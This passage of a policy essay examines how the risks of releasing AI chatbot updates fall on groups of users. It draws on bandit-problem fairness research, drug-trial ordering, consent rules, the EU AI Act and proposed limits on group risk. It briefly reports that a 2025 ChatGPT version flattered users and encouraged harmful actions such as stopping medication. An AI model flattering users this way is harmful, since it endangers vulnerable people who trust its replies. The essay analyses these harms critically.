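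The lessons did much less for people the earlier versions had already harmed. Georgetown Law asked how OpenAI had told users that they had received replies validating their doubts or encouraging impulsive actions. OpenAI explained the April failure on its website, but someone who had stopped taking medication on ChatGPT's advice was unlikely to look for a technical account of reward signals. The company could have sent a plain warning to everyone who had used the faulty version and urged anyone who had changed their medication to speak to a doctor.

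## What it costs to share the burden of learning fairly

A company could warn the people who used a faulty version at very little expense. Spreading the risk more evenly beforehand may have a larger downside, because the most efficient way to learn is sometimes to let one group do most of the testing. Mathematicians have calculated this loss of efficiency for a simplified situation called a bandit problem.

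### How a bandit problem works

The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. A gambler faces several machines that pay different amounts on average, and doesn't know which is best. Exploitation means playing the machine that has paid best so far, and exploration means trying the others to learn about them. The gambler risks missing the best machine by never exploring, but wastes money on bad ones by exploring too much.

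Doctors choosing between treatments have the same problem. Some clinical trials assign more patients to the treatment that seems to be working better, but such designs are still rare, according to *Multi-disciplinary fairness considerations in machine learning for clinical trials* (Chien, Deliu and colleagues, 2022).

The usual measure of what exploration costs is regret, which is how much people lose, on average, because they didn't all get the best option available to them:

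regret = sum over all choices of (average reward of the best available option − average reward of the option chosen)

If the best option yields an average reward of 0.7 and ten people get one that yields 0, the regret is 7. Group regret counts only the choices made for members of one group. Under a good policy, total regret grows with the logarithm of the number of choices, so it only doubles when that number rises from a thousand to a million.

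### Why the worse-off group does the exploring

*Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (Baek and Farias, 2021) studies how the burden of learning falls on groups that share their results. In its simplest example, people in group A can receive option 1, which has an average reward of 0, or option 2, which has an average reward of 0.5. People in group B can receive option 1 or option 3, which has an average reward of 0.7. Each new person is equally likely to come from either group. Nobody knows at first that option 1 is the worst of the three, so somebody has to try it.

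Someone in group A who tries option 1 loses 0.5 on average, while someone in group B loses 0.7, so the total loss is smallest when group A does the exploring. Group A loses less per trial only because its best option is worse.

Showing that option 1 is worse takes roughly 2 ln T ÷ gap² trials, where T is the total number of choices and the gap is the difference in average reward. With 3,000 choices, group A needs about 64 trials to rule out option 1, and group B, whose gap is wider, needs about 33. If the groups share results, about 64 trials in total are enough for both. The table uses Baek and Farias's formulas to compare three ways of dividing those trials between the groups.

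| Arrangement | Trials by A | Trials by B | A's regret | B's regret | Total regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each group learns alone | 64 | 33 | 32 | 23 | 55 |
| Lowest total regret | 64 | 0 | 32 | 0 | 32 |
| Nash solution (explained below) | 48 | 16 | 24 | 11 | 35 |

Under the policy with the lowest total regret, sharing saves group B everything and group A nothing.

A standard algorithm called UCB (upper confidence bound) produces this result without anyone intending it. For each option, UCB calculates the highest average reward that is still plausible, then picks the option with the highest figure. The figure for option 1 rises slowly while nobody tries it. Once it passes 0.5, UCB gives option 1 to someone in group A, and the disappointing result lowers the figure again. The figure rarely reaches 0.7, so group B rarely has to try option 1. When Baek and Farias simulated 3,000 choices,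 group B's regret stayed almost constant after about the first 200.

They also proved a general theorem for groups that each have a fixed list of options. If one group's best option is worse than every other group's, any policy that minimizes total regret in the long run leaves that group no better off than if it had learned alone. Such a policy scores minus infinity on their measure of fairness, the worst possible score.

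The theorem is troubling only when the group that gains nothing also makes a sacrifice for others. If option 1 were group A's best option, group A would use it anyway, and group B could learn from the results. The policy would still score minus infinity because group A would gain nothing from sharing, but nobody would have made a sacrifice.

### Dividing the gains by bargaining

Baek and Farias's alternative comes from the mathematician John Nash, who studied in 1950 how people should divide the gains from cooperating. Each group's gain is the regret it avoids compared with learning alone. The Nash solution maximizes the sum of the logarithms of these gains:

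log(gain of A) + log(gain of B)

The logarithm of a number near zero is a large negative number, so this rule never leaves a group with no gain if that group could gain something. In the example, let q be the share of the 64 trials that group B performs. Group A then gains about 32q and group B gains about 23 − 45q. The sum of the logarithms of these gains is highest when q is about 0.26, so group B should perform 16 of the trials.

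Nash showed that only this solution satisfies four conditions, or axioms, that a fair agreement might reasonably meet:

- No other agreement would make one group better off without making another worse off.
- Groups in identical positions gain equally.
- Changing the units in which one group's gains are measured doesn't change the agreement.
- Removing possible agreements that nobody chose doesn't change the agreement either.

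The condition about units is convenient because nobody has to weigh one group's benefits against another's. But it is a serious weakness when some harms are much graver than others. If each of group B's losses were a thousand times as bad, the Nash solution would still give group B 16 trials. Several moral theories of risk imply that grave harms deserve special priority, and anyone who agrees has reason to doubt that this allocation is fair.

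### The price of fairness

Baek and Farias define the price of fairness as the share of the total gain from cooperation that is lost by choosing the Nash solution over the policy with the lowest regret. In their simulation of the two-group example, total regret was 4.7% higher under the Nash solution after 3,000 choices, and the price of fairness was 6.5%. (The long-run formulas used in the table make regret about 10% higher.)

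They also applied the method to warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose can differ tenfold between patients. They used records of 5,700 patients from nine countries, sorted doses into low, medium and high, and calculated what it would cost three racial groups to learn the right dose. Only the relative sizes of these figures matter:

| | Race A | Race B | Race C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
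| Regret when learning alone | 25.6 | 74.8 | 78.6 | 179.1 |
| Gain under the lowest-regret policy | 23.7 | 69.2 | 7.6 | 100.4 |
| Gain under the Nash solution | 25.6 | 49.4 | 24.6 | 99.6 |

Under the Nash solution, the gain of the worst-off group, race C, more than tripled, while the total gain fell by 0.8%. The paper's discussion mistakenly names race B as the group that benefits. When Baek and Farias divided patients by age instead, those under 70 gained slightly more under the Nash solution, those 70 and over gained less, and the total gain fell by about 6%.

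The Nash solution leaves the burden unequal. Race A's regret falls to zero, while race C still bears about two thirds of the total. These results were calculated from a fitted model, and no patient received a dose because of them. The calculation also treats every wrong dose as equally bad, even though some can cause severe harm.

The price of fairness isn't always this low. Baek and Farias generated 500 random cases for each of several arrangements. When they assigned options to groups at random, the median price of fairness was 7.3% with three groups and 1.5% with fifty. In a skewed arrangement, one group had the best option of all and shared a different bad option with each of the others. The median price there was 33% with three groups and 52% with fifty, and in one case in twenty it was about 85% or more.

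The price is high in the skewed cases because the well-off group has to help every other group explore, and it loses more per trial than they do. Even at a price of 52%, the groups still save by cooperating instead of learning alone, though only about half as much as they could have.

Chatbot users may be closer to the skewed arrangement than to the warfarin patients, since most are in little danger and several small groups each face a different risk. Fairness won't necessarily cost 1% everywhere, but its cost should be calculated before it is rejected as too expensive.

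### Free riding on other people's results

Group B in the two-group example is a kind of free rider. Jung, Kannan and Lutz (2020) found in *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding* that the regret of someone who learns alone keeps growing, if slowly, while someone who can watch another person explore can keep total regret below a fixed amount, however long the process continues. If the other person is following a good enough policy, the free rider only needs to see that person's choices, not their results.

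Anyone who starts using a chatbot after its developer has repaired a dangerous fault is a free rider in this sense, usually without knowing it. Jung and colleagues show that free riding is harder when people differ, because the free rider then has to know both the other people's relevant characteristics and their results. Their guarantee also holds only if the free rider resembles some combination of the people who explored. By analogy, lessons from healthy adults may not help a teenager with psychosis much, and a rival company can't learn much from hearing that a model was withdrawn unless it also learns who was hurt and how.

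Free riding can also be stable. Barnea, Schlisselberg and Mansour (2026), in *Collaborating in Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents*, point out that if one participant does all the exploring and publishes the results while everyone else watches, nobody can do better by changing only their own strategy. They designed a system in which participants receive the others' results only after proving that they tried the option assigned to them. This gives participants a reason to keep exploring without payments.

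AI companies could exchange information about incidents in a similar way. But shutting out a company that contributed nothing would also leave its users exposed to faults that other companies already understood. And individual users couldn't bargain like this, because the company holds the data.

### Whether one group's presence can harm another

In the two-group example, group A neither gains nor loses from sharing. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) argues that the presence of a majority can make a minority worse off.

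In their example, an app sends drivers over one of two bridges. The majority, 95% of users, can reach only the top bridge. Most of the minority can reach only the bottom one, but 5% of the minority can use either. With everyone on the app, UCB soon has plenty of data about the top bridge, so it sends drivers who can use either bridge over the bottom one to collect more data there. If the top bridge is faster, those drivers lose time because the majority is on the app. Without the majority, UCB would have more data about the bottom bridge than the top one and would send those drivers over the top.

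If the bottom bridge is faster, the effect reverses and the majority's presence helps. Raghavan and colleagues proved that no algorithm can come close to the better result in both cases, because the bridges are too similar to tell soon enough which is faster.

Baek and Farias call the example "somewhat pathological". The difference between the bridges is 1/√T, so it shrinks as the planned length of the experiment, T, grows. If the difference stays fixed and the experiment continues indefinitely, the majority can only help the minority, apart from early losses that become negligible by comparison.

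Both results are correct, but they concern different periods. Early losses matter a lot for chatbots because companies replace their models within months, possibly before the long-run result applies. The bridge example is a poor model of grave harm to a few people. With a million drivers, the bridges differ by only 0.001, and 2,500 drivers have a choice. Even if all of them took the slower bridge, they would lose 2.5 units in total. But Baek and Farias's theory doesn't rule out larger harms. In the more general version they used for warfarin, they couldn't prove that the lowest-regret policy leaves no group worse off than it would be learning alone, so they had to assume it.

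Raghavan and colleagues also found that deliberate exploration is sometimes unnecessary. If people's circumstances vary enough, a company can learn almost as much by always choosing the option that currently looks best for each person, and the harm to the minority essentially disappears.

*Collaborative Min-Max Regret in Grouped Multi-Armed Bandits* (Blanchard and Goyal, 2025) presents an algorithm designed to minimize the worst-off group's regret over a fixed number of rounds, rather than in the long run. How much sharing results helps depends on how many options the groups have in common. If a hundred groups have all their options in common, the worst-off group's regret in the hardest cases can fall to roughly a tenth of what it would be if that group learned alone. If they have none in common, sharing results doesn't help.

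### Where AI releases differ

The bandit model fits some product tests quite well. Suppose a company wants to know how often a chatbot should suggest a break during long conversations. It can try different intervals with adults and teenagers, see how each group responds, and reverse a bad choice before it does much damage. It could then track each group's regret and make sure teenagers weren't always the ones who got the untested setting.

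But a company often gives all its users the same update, which leaves no exploration to divide among them. This was the case once OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o had reached everyone.

In the two-group example, each option is equally good for everyone who receives it, and the groups differ only in which options they have. Chatbot users, by contrast, mostly get the same version, but it affects them differently. A million untroubled adults could try an update without revealing what it does to someone in a manic episode. Moving the test to less vulnerable people would therefore relieve vulnerable users of the burden, but it would also remove the chance to learn how the update affects them. Medicine has a similar problem. Chien and colleagues note that women have notably more adverse drug reactions than men, yet few trials look for differences between the sexes.

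The warfarin version of the model allows an option to suit some people and not others, but the company must know which characteristics matter, and it often doesn't. Some newer methods share this limitation. *Fairness-Aware Design for Contextual Experiments* (Gan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) guarantees that every treatment goes to at least a minimum share of each group and calculates how many extra participants this requires, but the groups must be known in advance. The method also limits the average rate of wrong conclusions, weighted by group size. If that limit is 5%, the experiment could always reach the wrong conclusion about a group that makes up 1% of users and still meet the limit.

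A guaranteed minimum share is also the wrong protection when a treatment is dangerous, because some vulnerable people would have to receive it. *Fair Adaptive Experiments* (2023) describes a more suitable rule that makes a group more likely to get a treatment that helps it and less likely to get one that harms it. But a harmful treatment could still go to nearly half the group. A ceiling on each group's risk would protect its members more directly.

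When the groups are unknown, one option is to measure fairness between individuals. *Revisiting Social Welfare in Bandits* (Sarkar, Pandey and Chowdhury, 2025) does this by replacing the ordinary average of users' expected rewards with the geometric mean, which falls further when anyone does very badly. If 99 users can expect a reward of 1 and one can expect 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.99 and the geometric mean is about 0.955. The paper shows that trying every option equally for a short period and then switching to UCB does nearly as well on this measure as any method could.

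The guarantee weakens as the measure gives more weight to the worst-off person. It becomes meaningless when only that person counts, because somebody has to go first and no policy can promise that person a good result. The guarantee also depends on the assumption that no option is harmful on average, as when researchers have screened treatments beforehand. An AI update can easily meet that condition and still seriously harm a few people.

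Even the geometric mean can hide a very bad outcome for one user. *Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits* (2026) points out that the usual calculation averages each user's reward over the algorithm's random choices before taking the geometric mean. Suppose a lottery gives one user in a hundred, chosen at random, a reward of 0 and everyone else 1. Each user's expected reward is 0.99, so the geometric mean is also 0.99 and the lottery looks perfectly fair, although one person ends up with nothing.

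Bandit models also assume that learning requires trying options on real people and that the algorithm has data on the actual outcomes. Either assumption can fail for a chatbot because simulated users can sometimes replace real ones and thumbs-up ratings can hide harm.

### Death is not a small regret

The most serious difference is that some losses are permanent. A policy with low regret occasionally retries a bad option in case the early results were misleading. That is sensible for slot machines, but no decent company would keep testing a version that it knew had probably killed someone just to be more certain.

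Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, explain that the usual goal in online learning allows any number of very harmful mistakes, as long as the average loss per decision approaches zero. If a company halves the average risk per conversation but the number of conversations quadruples, twice as many people are harmed.

Multiplying the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step gives the chance of avoiding it altogether. If each of a million conversations independently carries a one-in-a-million risk of a death, the average risk looks negligible, but the chance that nobody dies is only about 37%.

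A learner that can only try things for itself can't solve this problem, because any untried action might be wonderful or disastrous. Plaut and colleagues let the learner ask a mentor what to do in unfamiliar situations. They proved that, under certain conditions, the learner can become almost as safe as the mentor while asking for help less and less often. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to a learner that also has to perform its ordinary task well.

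For a chatbot, the mentor might be a clinician who advises on a conversation before the chatbot replies. This would take the clinician's time, but it would avoid harming early users to learn which replies are dangerous. It works only if the chatbot can detect when it needs help. Plaut and colleagues assume that what is safe in one situation is probably safe in a similar one, but a conversation with someone who is becoming delusional about physics may look much like one with someone who just enjoys the subject.

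## Who should be exposed first, and with what consent

A company that can learn about a new version only by giving it to people can still choose who goes first. Hardly anyone objects to a safer order, because supporters of early release want to learn with the least harm and contractualists want to protect whoever has the most to lose. If a company could find every fault by exposing only hardy, willing people, little disagreement would remain. Medicine has tested drugs in careful sequences for decades, and this prevents a lot of harm, but some vulnerable people still have to take the drug eventually.

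### How drug trials order exposure

Researchers usually test a new drug on animals and then on people in three phases. In phase 1, they give it to about 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers, to find a safe dose. In phase 2, up to several hundred patients take it, which gives early evidence of whether it works. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in roughly 300 to 3,000 patients. Monitoring continues after approval, because a side effect that affects one patient in 10,000 will probably not appear among 3,000.

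Phase 1 trials use dose escalation so that a dangerous dose harms only a few people. In a common design for cancer drugs, three patients receive a low dose. If none has a serious side effect, the next three receive a higher one. If one has, three more patients receive the same dose. If two or more patients at a dose have serious side effects, the researchers go no higher.

The interval between exposures matters too. In London in 2006, researchers gave six healthy men an antibody called TGN1412, starting each infusion about ten minutes after the last. The dose was 1/500 of what monkeys had tolerated. All six men suffered multiple organ failure but survived. The first symptoms appeared within about 90 minutes, so a pause of a few hours after the first man would have spared the other five. Regulators now recommend treating one person first and waiting before treating others.

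Many large trials also have a data monitoring board, independent experts who review the results while the trial is running and can recommend stopping it if one treatment is clearly causing harm. The board follows rules set in advance, because checking the data five times, at the usual 5% threshold each time, gives about a 14% chance of a false alarm.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial shows why such boards are useful. In the 1980s, doctors prescribed certain drugs to heart attack survivors because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which predicted death. In 1989, the researchers stopped giving patients two of the drugs after 56 of the 730 patients taking them had died, compared with 22 of 725 taking a placebo. The drugs had increased deaths even though they suppressed irregular heartbeats. A company that relies on thumbs-up ratings could make a similar mistake.

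### How software rollouts differ

An A/B test assigns users at random, so it includes people in crisis from the first day. Companies also often start with paying subscribers, but paying doesn't show that a user is resilient, and someone who depends on a chatbot for companionship has a reason to pay for it. The people who decide whether to continue a test or rollout usually work for the company that built the product.

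Millar and Heppner point out that even during the COVID-19 pandemic, when people were desperate for a vaccine, it would have seemed grossly irresponsible to release one widely and test its safety afterward. Unlike an injection, a software update can be withdrawn within a day. That is a good reason to allow quicker tests of faults that do little lasting damage, but not of faults that might contribute to a psychotic episode or a suicide.

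OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019 was closer to dose escalation. The company published versions with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. Between releases, it looked for misuse and worked with outside researchers. In a survey by researchers at Cornell, people rated the credibility of text from the three larger models at 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10. The last increase in size made the text only slightly more convincing, which was some reassurance before OpenAI published the full model.

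OpenAI increased the power of the model rather than the number of people who could use it. This suited the danger it had in mind, because the likely victims of AI-written disinformation were bystanders. A company can protect bystanders only by limiting what users can do to them, not by choosing resilient users. Caution also mattered more because OpenAI was publishing the models themselves and couldn't recall downloaded copies.

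### The dilemma of the early user

A company could copy phase 1 clinical trials by starting with its own staff and robust adult volunteers. This spares vulnerable people at first, but the company learns nothing about how the AI affects them.

A rule of thumb in statistics is that if nobody in a test of n people is harmed, the risk to people like them is probably below 3/n. If 3,000 staff and volunteers use a new version without injury, their risk is probably below 1 in 1,000. But if none of them was prone to delusions, the result is compatible with a 5% risk to people who are. At that risk, releasing the version to a million users, of whom 10,000 are prone to delusions, would harm about 500 of them. A good result from the volunteers may even increase the harm by persuading the company to widen access quickly.

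Drug trials avoid some of this problem because phases 2 and 3 include patients with the disease the drug is meant to treat. A chatbot update isn't designed to treat a disease, so nobody has to test it on people with psychosis before release. They are then first exposed to it in ordinary use, much as newborns once were to chloramphenicol.

One answer is to recruit consenting members of the vulnerable group and supervise them clinically, as the Therabot trial did. If a version harmed 5% of people in that group, a study of 300 would almost certainly include cases, and staff could step in early. If it harmed 1 in 1,000, the study would have only about a 26% chance of including even one case. Supervision also changes what researchers measure, since a participant who knows that clinicians read every message may hold back, and one who gets a phone call in time may avoid a breakdown that an ordinary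 user would have had. An eight-week trial is also too slow to run for every update, and makes more sense for a new personality or a long-term memory feature than for a small formatting change.

Testing an AI system on simulated patients is faster than testing it on real ones and exposes nobody to risk. Like animal tests, it can rule out the worst candidates but can't show that the rest are safe. The drug TGN1412, for example, passed its tests in monkeys but seriously harmed volunteers in its first human trial.

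The remaining option is to widen access slowly and watch closely. Suppose a new version raises the share of vulnerable users who suffer serious harm in a month from 2% to 4%. If the company gives it to 100 vulnerable users, then 1,000 more, then 10,000 more, it will seriously harm about 2, 20 and 200 additional people. The first group is too small to reveal the difference, but comparing the second group with 1,000 similar people using the old version would probably reveal it. If the company stopped there, the new version would have harmed about 22 people instead of 222. This works only if the company can tell who is vulnerable and notices the harm, and the 22 people may never have agreed to take the risk.

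A company can combine these methods. It could use simulated patients to reject the worst versions, look for common harms among supervised volunteers, and then widen access slowly to catch rarer ones. Each step would leave less risk for the next group. But the last step would still endanger some people, so a safer order would narrow the moral dispute but not settle it.

### A reviewed rollout in Kenya

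A 2025 test of a medical tool in Nairobi is one of the better examples of a careful rollout. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics there, worked with OpenAI on AI Consult, a tool based on GPT-4o that checks a clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compares clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. In the 5,666 visits whose records independent doctors reviewed, clinicians with the tool made 13% fewer treatment errors and 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or about one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits.

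A Kenyan ethics committee had approved the study. The AI's advice went only to clinicians, who could ignore it. Penda had also learned from an earlier version, which clinicians had to remember to consult, and coached them in using the new one. Eventually, about 20% of visits in the group with the tool ended with a red warning unresolved, compared with about 40% in the other group.

The evidence that patients became healthier is weaker. Afterward, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The reviewers worked from written notes, and the tool encouraged clinicians to write better notes, which may have influenced the reviewers' judgments. A study of this size could also have missed a rare but serious harm.

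Still, Penda's patients were in a much better position than most people who receive a chatbot update. They could benefit from the tool themselves, and a trained person could catch its mistakes before they affected the patient. A crisis line could copy this arrangement fairly easily, but it would be much harder for a chatbot that people use alone.

### Screening by age

A company that wants to protect a group during a rollout has to know who is in that group. Age is one of the easier characteristics to check, and OpenAI has tried to estimate it for all its consumer accounts. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a system that uses the age a user gives, how long the account has existed, when the person is active and how they use ChatGPT. This screening, meant to protect teenagers from the risks of iterative deployment, is also being developed through deployment, since OpenAI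 said that deploying the system would help it learn which signals improve accuracy.

In August 2026, OpenAI launched a separate version of ChatGPT for teenagers. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), users are placed in this version automatically if they give their age as 13 to 17 or if the system estimates that they are under 18. The teen version should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. It suggests breaks, and parents who have linked their accounts can get alerts in some dangerous situations. OpenAI expected to finish the worldwide rollout within two weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s*.

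With a separate version for teenagers, a company could give a new model to adults first and to teenagers only after it had passed tests designed for them. But this depends on identifying users' ages correctly. Suppose 50 million of a billion users are under 18. If the company mistakes one in ten of them for adults, 5 million teenagers will get the adult version. If it also mistakes 2% of adults for teenagers, 19 million adults will get the teen version.

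Putting an adult in teen mode is an easier mistake to correct than giving a teenager the adult version. Adults in teen mode tend to complain, and they can have the teen protections removed by verifying their age, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that some were worried about the privacy of doing so. A teenager with the adult version has little reason to report the error. Parents can't correct it because only the account holder can verify their age, according to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*. If OpenAI learns mainly from complaints and verifications, it will hear much more about adults it has inconvenienced than about teenagers it has missed.

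Sorting users correctly also achieves little if the protections don't work. The advocacy group Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts, some before the teen version launched and some after. In *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, Fowler (2026) describes a tester who posed as a 13-year-old and talked about harming herself for 15 minutes. The account was linked to a parent's, but no alert arrived. On another account, a tester wrote about needing "a plan to end it" during a 30-minute conversation, and again no alert arrived. Even an hour of talk about self-harm or hiding an eating disorder produced no alert.

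*OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports the testing group's conclusion that the protections don't work as promised. Some guardrails other than the parent alerts did work, and because the testers used new accounts, the results don't show how often alerts fail for real families. The failed alerts are still particularly troubling because the danger was so obvious. A parent who trusts the alerts may also watch a child less closely than a parent who has none.

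Fowler, who works with the group's testing institute, wants OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until it fixes these problems. But a ban would depend on the same age prediction, and the teenagers it missed would be using the adult version. The ban would probably still protect many of the others, but they would lose whatever help they now get from ChatGPT.

### What makes consent meaningful

Terms of service usually fall well short of informed consent. People accept them when they sign up, perhaps years before the company designs a particular test, so the terms can't describe that test's risks. Anyone who refuses the terms can't use the product at all.

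Hardly anyone reads terms of service. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join an invented social network. Its terms required users to hand over their first-born child as payment, and 98% of the students missed this. This is rather good evidence that clicking "agree" doesn't mean someone has understood the agreement.

A plain label is better, but it may not be enough. Tesla has described many of its automated driving features as "beta" versions for years, and Millar and Heppner doubt that drivers fully appreciate what this means for their own safety or anyone else's. Evidence they cite suggests that the drivers received no formal training in how to use the systems. They also cite figures, published in 2023, linking the systems to 736 crashes since 2019, 17 of them fatal. (These figures don't show how many of the crashes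 a human driver would have avoided.)

Asking people to opt in to a specific test fixes several of these problems. The company can explain what has changed, what it is unsure about and how to switch back. Before the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, for example, OpenAI could have told volunteers about its testers' doubts.

Volunteers may differ from other users, so results from them may not apply to everyone else. They may also be more vulnerable than average. Someone deeply attached to a chatbot, for example, is probably more likely than most to volunteer for a warmer version. A company that relies on volunteers therefore still has to screen and monitor them.

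The right to refuse also requires a real alternative. Users can decline an update only while the company keeps the old version running, and companies eventually retire old versions. Mollen considers a more extreme case, experimental homes whose residents are research subjects. A resident may be able to leave the study only by moving out. Leaving a chatbot is much easier than moving house, though it may not feel that way to someone who depends on it.

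### People who can't consent

A person in a mental health crisis may be unable to weigh the risks of an experiment. This isn't true of everyone with a psychiatric diagnosis, and researchers usually assess whether someone can make a particular decision at a particular time. Chatbot companies rarely do this. If a user believes the chatbot is sending them secret messages, clicking "yes" on a consent form is very weak evidence that they understand the risks and accept them.

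Consent in advance might help some people. Patients with bipolar disorder sometimes write down, while they are well, which treatments they would accept during an episode. A chatbot company could similarly let users choose in advance whether to receive experimental versions and whom it should contact in an emergency. But this can help only people who know they are at risk, and someone having a first psychotic episode usually did not expect it.

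US rules also allow some emergency research without consent, such as research on unconscious patients. The condition must be life-threatening, existing treatments must be unproven or unsatisfactory, and the study must offer patients a prospect of direct benefit. Researchers must consult the community beforehand and announce the study publicly. A similar standard might allow an experiment testing whether a chatbot can better help suicidal users, but it would not allow an update that saves most people a little time.

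OpenAI enrolls teenagers in ChatGPT for Teens automatically, without the parental permission and child's assent that research on children normally requires. But enrolling a child in a safer version needs less justification than enrolling one in a riskier test. Strictly requiring parental permission can also exclude the children who most need help, such as a teenager who wants to talk about violence at home. US research rules allow for this by letting a review board waive parental permission in some cases, such as studies of neglected or abused children, if another suitable protection replaces it.

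Most bystanders could consent, but nobody asks them. A Tesla owner can read the manual, but a cyclist on the same road can't find out which cars are running beta software. Mollen calls it "coupling" when a real-world test ties people's ordinary options to taking part in research. For example, if a city tests mood-altering street lights in a nightlife district, anyone who goes out there becomes a subject. A company that can't ask every bystander can still consult groups that represent them and avoid tests that would be acceptable only with each person's consent.

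### The European rules on real-world testing

The European Union's AI Act contains a rare legal requirement for consent to AI tests outside the laboratory. *Article 60 Testing of High-Risk AI Systems in Real World Conditions*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the original text, lists the conditions. A company must get a national regulator's approval for its testing plan, though silence for 30 days counts as approval unless national law provides otherwise. The test may last up to six months and can be extended once for another six. Qualified people must oversee it, and the company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

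Participants can withdraw at any time without giving a reason or suffering any disadvantage, and can ask the company to delete their data. The company must report serious incidents, and if it can't reduce the danger immediately, it must suspend or end the test. It is liable for damage under ordinary liability laws. Police tests can go ahead without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but those tests must have no negative effect on the people involved.

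Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions* lists what participants must learn before they agree, including the test's purpose, its expected length, their right to refuse or withdraw, and how to ask for a decision to be reversed. The company must record their consent and give them a copy. This is far better than terms of service. Surprisingly, the list mentions only "possible inconvenience" and not the risk of serious harm.

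Article 60 also requires appropriate protection for people who are vulnerable because of age or disability. Someone who has just been divorced and is sleeping badly would not obviously qualify. Its requirement that decisions be reversible works well for a rejected job application, but a company can't reverse a month of conversations that have convinced someone they are being followed.

The articles don't cover most chatbot releases. They apply to tests of high-risk systems before those systems go on the market. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services as examples of high-risk fields. An ordinary A/B test of an update to a general chatbot therefore usually falls outside the articles, however many vulnerable people it includes.

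A 2026 EU amendment, available on EUR-Lex, extended Article 60 to AI in several kinds of regulated products and added Article 60a, which lets member states allow road tests of AI in cars, among other things. These tests also require participants' consent, but Article 60a omits the condition that decisions be reversible, presumably because some failures, such as a car not braking, can't be reversed.

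The testing rules took effect on August 2, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*. But the amendment postponed the main duties for finished high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. On paper, a company that wants to try out a hiring system on a few hundred applicants now needs their consent and a regulator's approval, while until December 2027 it can sell the finished system without meeting those duties. This is much the same inconsistency that Smithells complained about in medicine in the 1970s. (The postponement also covers the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk, so it is not entirely clear whom Article 60 binds in the meantime.)

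## What limits on group risk would require in practice

The EU's testing rules tell companies how to run a test, but they don't limit how much risk any one group may bear. A distributional constraint would set such a limit. There are at least four ways to write one:

- Risk ceiling: no group's chance of serious harm from the product may exceed a fixed level, such as 1 in 1,000 per year.
- No group worse off: a new version may not raise any group's chance of serious harm above its level under the old version.
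- No negative balance: for every group, the expected benefits of switching to the new version must at least equal the expected harm.
- Compensation: the company may release the version but must pay the people it harms.

Compensation isn't strictly a limit on risk, but it changes who ends up bearing the cost.

### Testing the rules on one update

The chatbot update discussed earlier gives each of a million users 1 unit of benefit. It also gives 1,000 people who are prone to delusions a 5% chance of a breakdown, which does 10,000 units of harm. The table shows how each rule would treat this update and four variations, assuming that any breakdowns happen within a year.

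| Release | Ceiling of 1 in 1,000 | No group worse off | No negative balance | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The update as described | Block | Block | Block | Allow, and pay for about 50 breakdowns |
| The same update, before anyone has tested how it affects people prone to delusions | Delay | Delay | Delay | Allow, and pay for about 50 breakdowns |
| The update plus a crisis feature worth 600 units to each of the 1,000 | Block | Block | Allow | Allow, and pay for about 50 breakdowns |
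| A different update that cuts the group's risk from 8% to 5% | Block | Allow | Allow | Allow, and pay for about 50 breakdowns |
| The update as described, withheld from the 1,000 | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow, with nothing to pay |

If the company can identify the 1,000, it can give the update to everyone else and produce 999,000 units of benefit with no breakdowns. Releasing it to all million users produces a net gain of only 500,000. So a limit on group risk can increase the total benefit, and in this case nearly doubles it.

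An imperfect detector would do almost as well. If it caught 90% of the 1,000 and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, there would be about five breakdowns and a net gain of about 939,000 units. But the 1,000 would still face an average risk of 1 in 200, five times the ceiling. To meet the ceiling, the detector would have to catch 98% of them.

The ceiling would block the update that cuts the group's risk from 8% to 5%, because 5% is still too high, and leave the group with the more dangerous version. It should therefore apply to the version already in use and require the company to fix that version or withdraw it from the group. It should also cover a year's releases together, since twenty updates that each added a risk of 1 in 1,000 would together add about 2%.

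The rule against making any group worse off avoids that flaw but still lets a group's risk rise gradually. No test can prove that two versions are exactly equally safe, so in practice a company would have to show that the new one is, say, no more than 10% more dangerous. If ten updates each raised a group's risk by 10%, it would grow to about 2.6 times its original level. Drug researchers call a similar problem biocreep. Comparing each version with the safest earlier one, and not just with the latest, largely prevents this buildup.

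The balance rule would allow the update with the crisis feature because the 1,000 gain an average of 101 units each, although about 50 of them still have breakdowns. That risk may be acceptable for a therapy tool that people chose knowing about it, but it is harder to defend for an update they received by default. The rule also requires someone to put a value on a breakdown. A company that valued one at 20 units instead of 10,000 could release the original update, so the company shouldn't choose that value.

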